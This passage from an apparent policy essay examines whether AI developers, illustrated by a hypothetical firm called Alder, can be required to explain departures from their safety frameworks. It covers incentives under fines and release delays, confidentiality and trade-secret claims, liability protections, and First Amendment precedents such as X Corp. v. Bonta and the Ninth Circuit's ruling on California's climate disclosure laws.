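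Fines of this size already exist in Europe. Under the AI Act, a developer with a turnover of $10 billion could owe up to $300 million. With a 30 per cent chance of detection, the expected fine at that maximum would be $90 million, more than Alder would gain. The fine is for breaking the Act, though, not for departing from a framework as such.

The reviewer's power to delay a release affects Alder's incentives more directly, because a delay can eliminate the $50 million gain. Suppose Alder reports its plan and the reviewer rejects it. If Alder then keeps its promise and releases the model a week later, it has lost only the time it took to do the paperwork. The public is protected because the departure never happened. But nothing discourages Alder from trying again with the next model. Even if its chance of approval were only 50%, it would gain $25 million on average by asking.

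Alder would be more careful if a rejection left it worse off than compliance. Perhaps it gave up its booking at the testing laboratory and must wait an extra three weeks, at a cost of $150 million. It would then gain by asking only if its chance of approval were above 75 per cent. The reviewer can get this effect without adding a delay as punishment, by refusing to accept Alder's failure to prepare as a reason for skipping the test.

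### Can a developer explain itself safely?

An honest explanation can help attackers. If Alder's filters block dangerous questions in English but not in other languages, disclosing this would tell attackers which languages to use. Alder needs to tell the reviewer about the gap at once, but it can withhold the details from the public until it has fixed the gap, provided that it discloses in the published version that there is a weakness and the reviewer checks the repair.

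California already keeps some safety reports confidential. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law, which exempts three kinds of report from public records requests: reports of critical safety incidents, developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and reports from protected whistleblowers. For the risk assessments, the state must also limit access to officials with "a specific need to know". A developer's reasons for departing from its framework would fit none of these categories, so legislators would have to add a fourth exemption to keep them confidential.

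The law lets officials share even confidential incident and whistleblower reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. A duty to explain departures would need similar limits, or tighter ones for details that could help someone steal a model's weights.

Developers will also say that their reasons contain trade secrets. xAI made this argument against AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. According to *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026), xAI claimed that the law violated the Fifth Amendment's protection of private property by forcing it to disclose trade secrets. In March 2026, a federal court refused to block the law. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block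 California AI training data law* reports that xAI had not identified its secrets precisely enough to distinguish them from general knowledge in the field.

A reviewer could require the same precision from a developer that wanted to redact its explanation. Alder might have good reason to hide how its filters work, but it would have a weak case for hiding the fact that the laboratory was fully booked.

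Legal liability is a harder problem. American companies, unlike individuals, have no constitutional right against self-incrimination, so the state can make Alder hand over its records. But because regulators and injured people could use Alder's statement in court, its lawyers may replace a frank account with boilerplate and advise safety staff not to put objections in writing. The person who approved the departure, whom the model text requires Alder to name, may be especially reluctant to say much.

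Lawmakers could bar the use of a timely and truthful statement as proof of liability. American law already prevents people who sue over a plane crash from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report as evidence. The protection for Alder should cover only the statement. The test results, emails and system logs would remain available, so Alder couldn't make damaging evidence unusable by copying it into an explanation. Alder should also lose the protection if it knew the statement was false.

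Someone harmed by the model would still lose a convenient summary of what went wrong. That loss is worth accepting only if the protection makes developers' statements franker. A cautious legislature could begin by protecting the statements from use in private lawsuits, while letting the regulator rely on them when deciding whether to delay a release.

### Can an American law compel reasons?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and it protects companies too. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, by Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), describes three tests that a court might apply to a law requiring disclosure:

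- **Strict scrutiny** is the usual test for laws that dictate what someone must say. The law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest, and few laws pass.
- **Intermediate scrutiny** applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and require no more than necessary.
- ***Zauderer* review**, named after a 1985 case, is the most lenient. It applies to commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", and most laws survive it.

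The most awkward precedent for a duty to explain is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (Smith, 2024), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. California had required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined six kinds of content, including hate speech and disinformation, and how they dealt with each. X Corp., which owns the former Twitter, sued. The trial judge applied the lenient test and let the law stand. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and ordered the judge to block the parts about the six kinds of content.

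Judge Smith accepted that a platform's existing policies might be commercial speech, but said the platform's opinions about those policies and its reasons for them were "different in character and kind". The court thought California might have informed consumers in other ways, for instance by requiring a sample of removed posts without an explanation of why the company had removed them. Read literally, this reasoning would count against any law that requires a company to give reasons.

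The ruling can be read more narrowly. The court was worried about companies having to take positions on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics", and whether a model refused a fifth of its test questions is not such a topic. The court also did not decide whether California could make platforms describe changes to their terms of service and how they enforced those terms. Those disclosures are closer to what a developer would have to report about its framework.

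Other decisions support both sides. AEI recounts that shortly before *X Corp.*, the same court blocked a law that made online businesses report on how they assessed and reduced the risk of exposing children to harmful content. The court objected that the law turned the businesses into "censors for the State", a concern that has little to do with testing a model for biological risks. But Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts have also struck down cancer warnings because scientists disagreed about the danger, as they do about the dangers of AI. However, courts have applied the lenient test to a federal rule that made companies give their reasons for buying back their own shares, and not just the facts.

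The Ninth Circuit made a clearer distinction on 9 November 2026, in a case about California's climate disclosure laws. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) reports that the court let the state require large companies to disclose emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. The court treated these disclosures as commercial speech because they were factual and mattered to investors. But it held that a second law, which required reports on the financial risks of climate change, was probably unconstitutional.

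According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court objected that the second law made companies predict uncertain events, such as future legislation, and judge how climate change should influence their business. Applied to Alder's explanation for its late biological evaluation, the distinction might work like this:

| What Alder must state | Type of statement | How safe the requirement looks |
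|---|---|---|
| It promised 14 days between evaluation and release, and is allowing five | Fact about its own conduct | Fairly safe |
| The model refused a fifth of the test questions | Fact about its product | Fairly safe |
| It is not waiting because customers expect the model on 30 June | Reason | Uncertain |
| The departure will not increase the risk of severe harm | Prediction and judgement | Most at risk |

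Unfortunately, the last statement is the one the reviewer most wants. Requiring even the factual statements may be harder to defend if Alder uses the model only inside the company, because no customer is deciding whether to buy it. The state could argue that investors still need the information.

California would also need evidence that the duty worked. The Ninth Circuit credited studies that found emissions fell by about 7 to 8 per cent when companies had to report them. It rejected the requirement to report suppliers' and customers' emissions partly because the state had no similar evidence for it. Nobody can yet have comparable evidence for making AI developers explain departures, because none has had to do so.

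A duty to explain is probably easier to defend if it comes with a duty to comply. In the climate case, the court suggested that California could regulate emissions directly instead of making companies talk about them. Similarly, the state could require Alder to keep its safety promises and let it submit evidence if it wanted an exception. If Alder ran the test, it would not have to give its opinion. This is another reason to keep the duty to comply and treat explanations as a defence for breaching it.

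The argument might still fail. In *X Corp.*, California argued that its law didn't require platforms to adopt any view on hate speech, only to report a policy if they had one. Judge Smith called that "immaterial or at least non-dispositive". Keeping the explanation between the developer and the state might not help either, since the law in *X Corp.* concerned reports to the Attorney General.

A ruling specifically on AI may come soon. As well as its trade secret claim, xAI argued that AB 2013 violated its right to free speech. The trial judge thought the summaries of training data were probably commercial speech, because they helped the public compare models, and applied intermediate scrutiny. He declined to block the law but said xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later. The company asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse that decision on 18 November, and the court had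 not published a ruling ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling could undo other disclosure laws. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief on the other side, which argues that AI companies control what the public can learn about their systems and that transparency laws help people make informed choices. A decision limited to training data would not settle the legal status of safety explanations. The climate ruling isn't final either, because the judges were divided and decided only which claims were likely to succeed.

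Lawmakers can prepare for an unfavourable ruling by keeping facts and judgements in separate sections and stating that if a court strikes down one section, the others survive. California's AI safety law already has such a clause. If a court then removed the requirement for Alder to assess the risk of its own departure, the reviewer would still receive the test results and could assess the risk itself.
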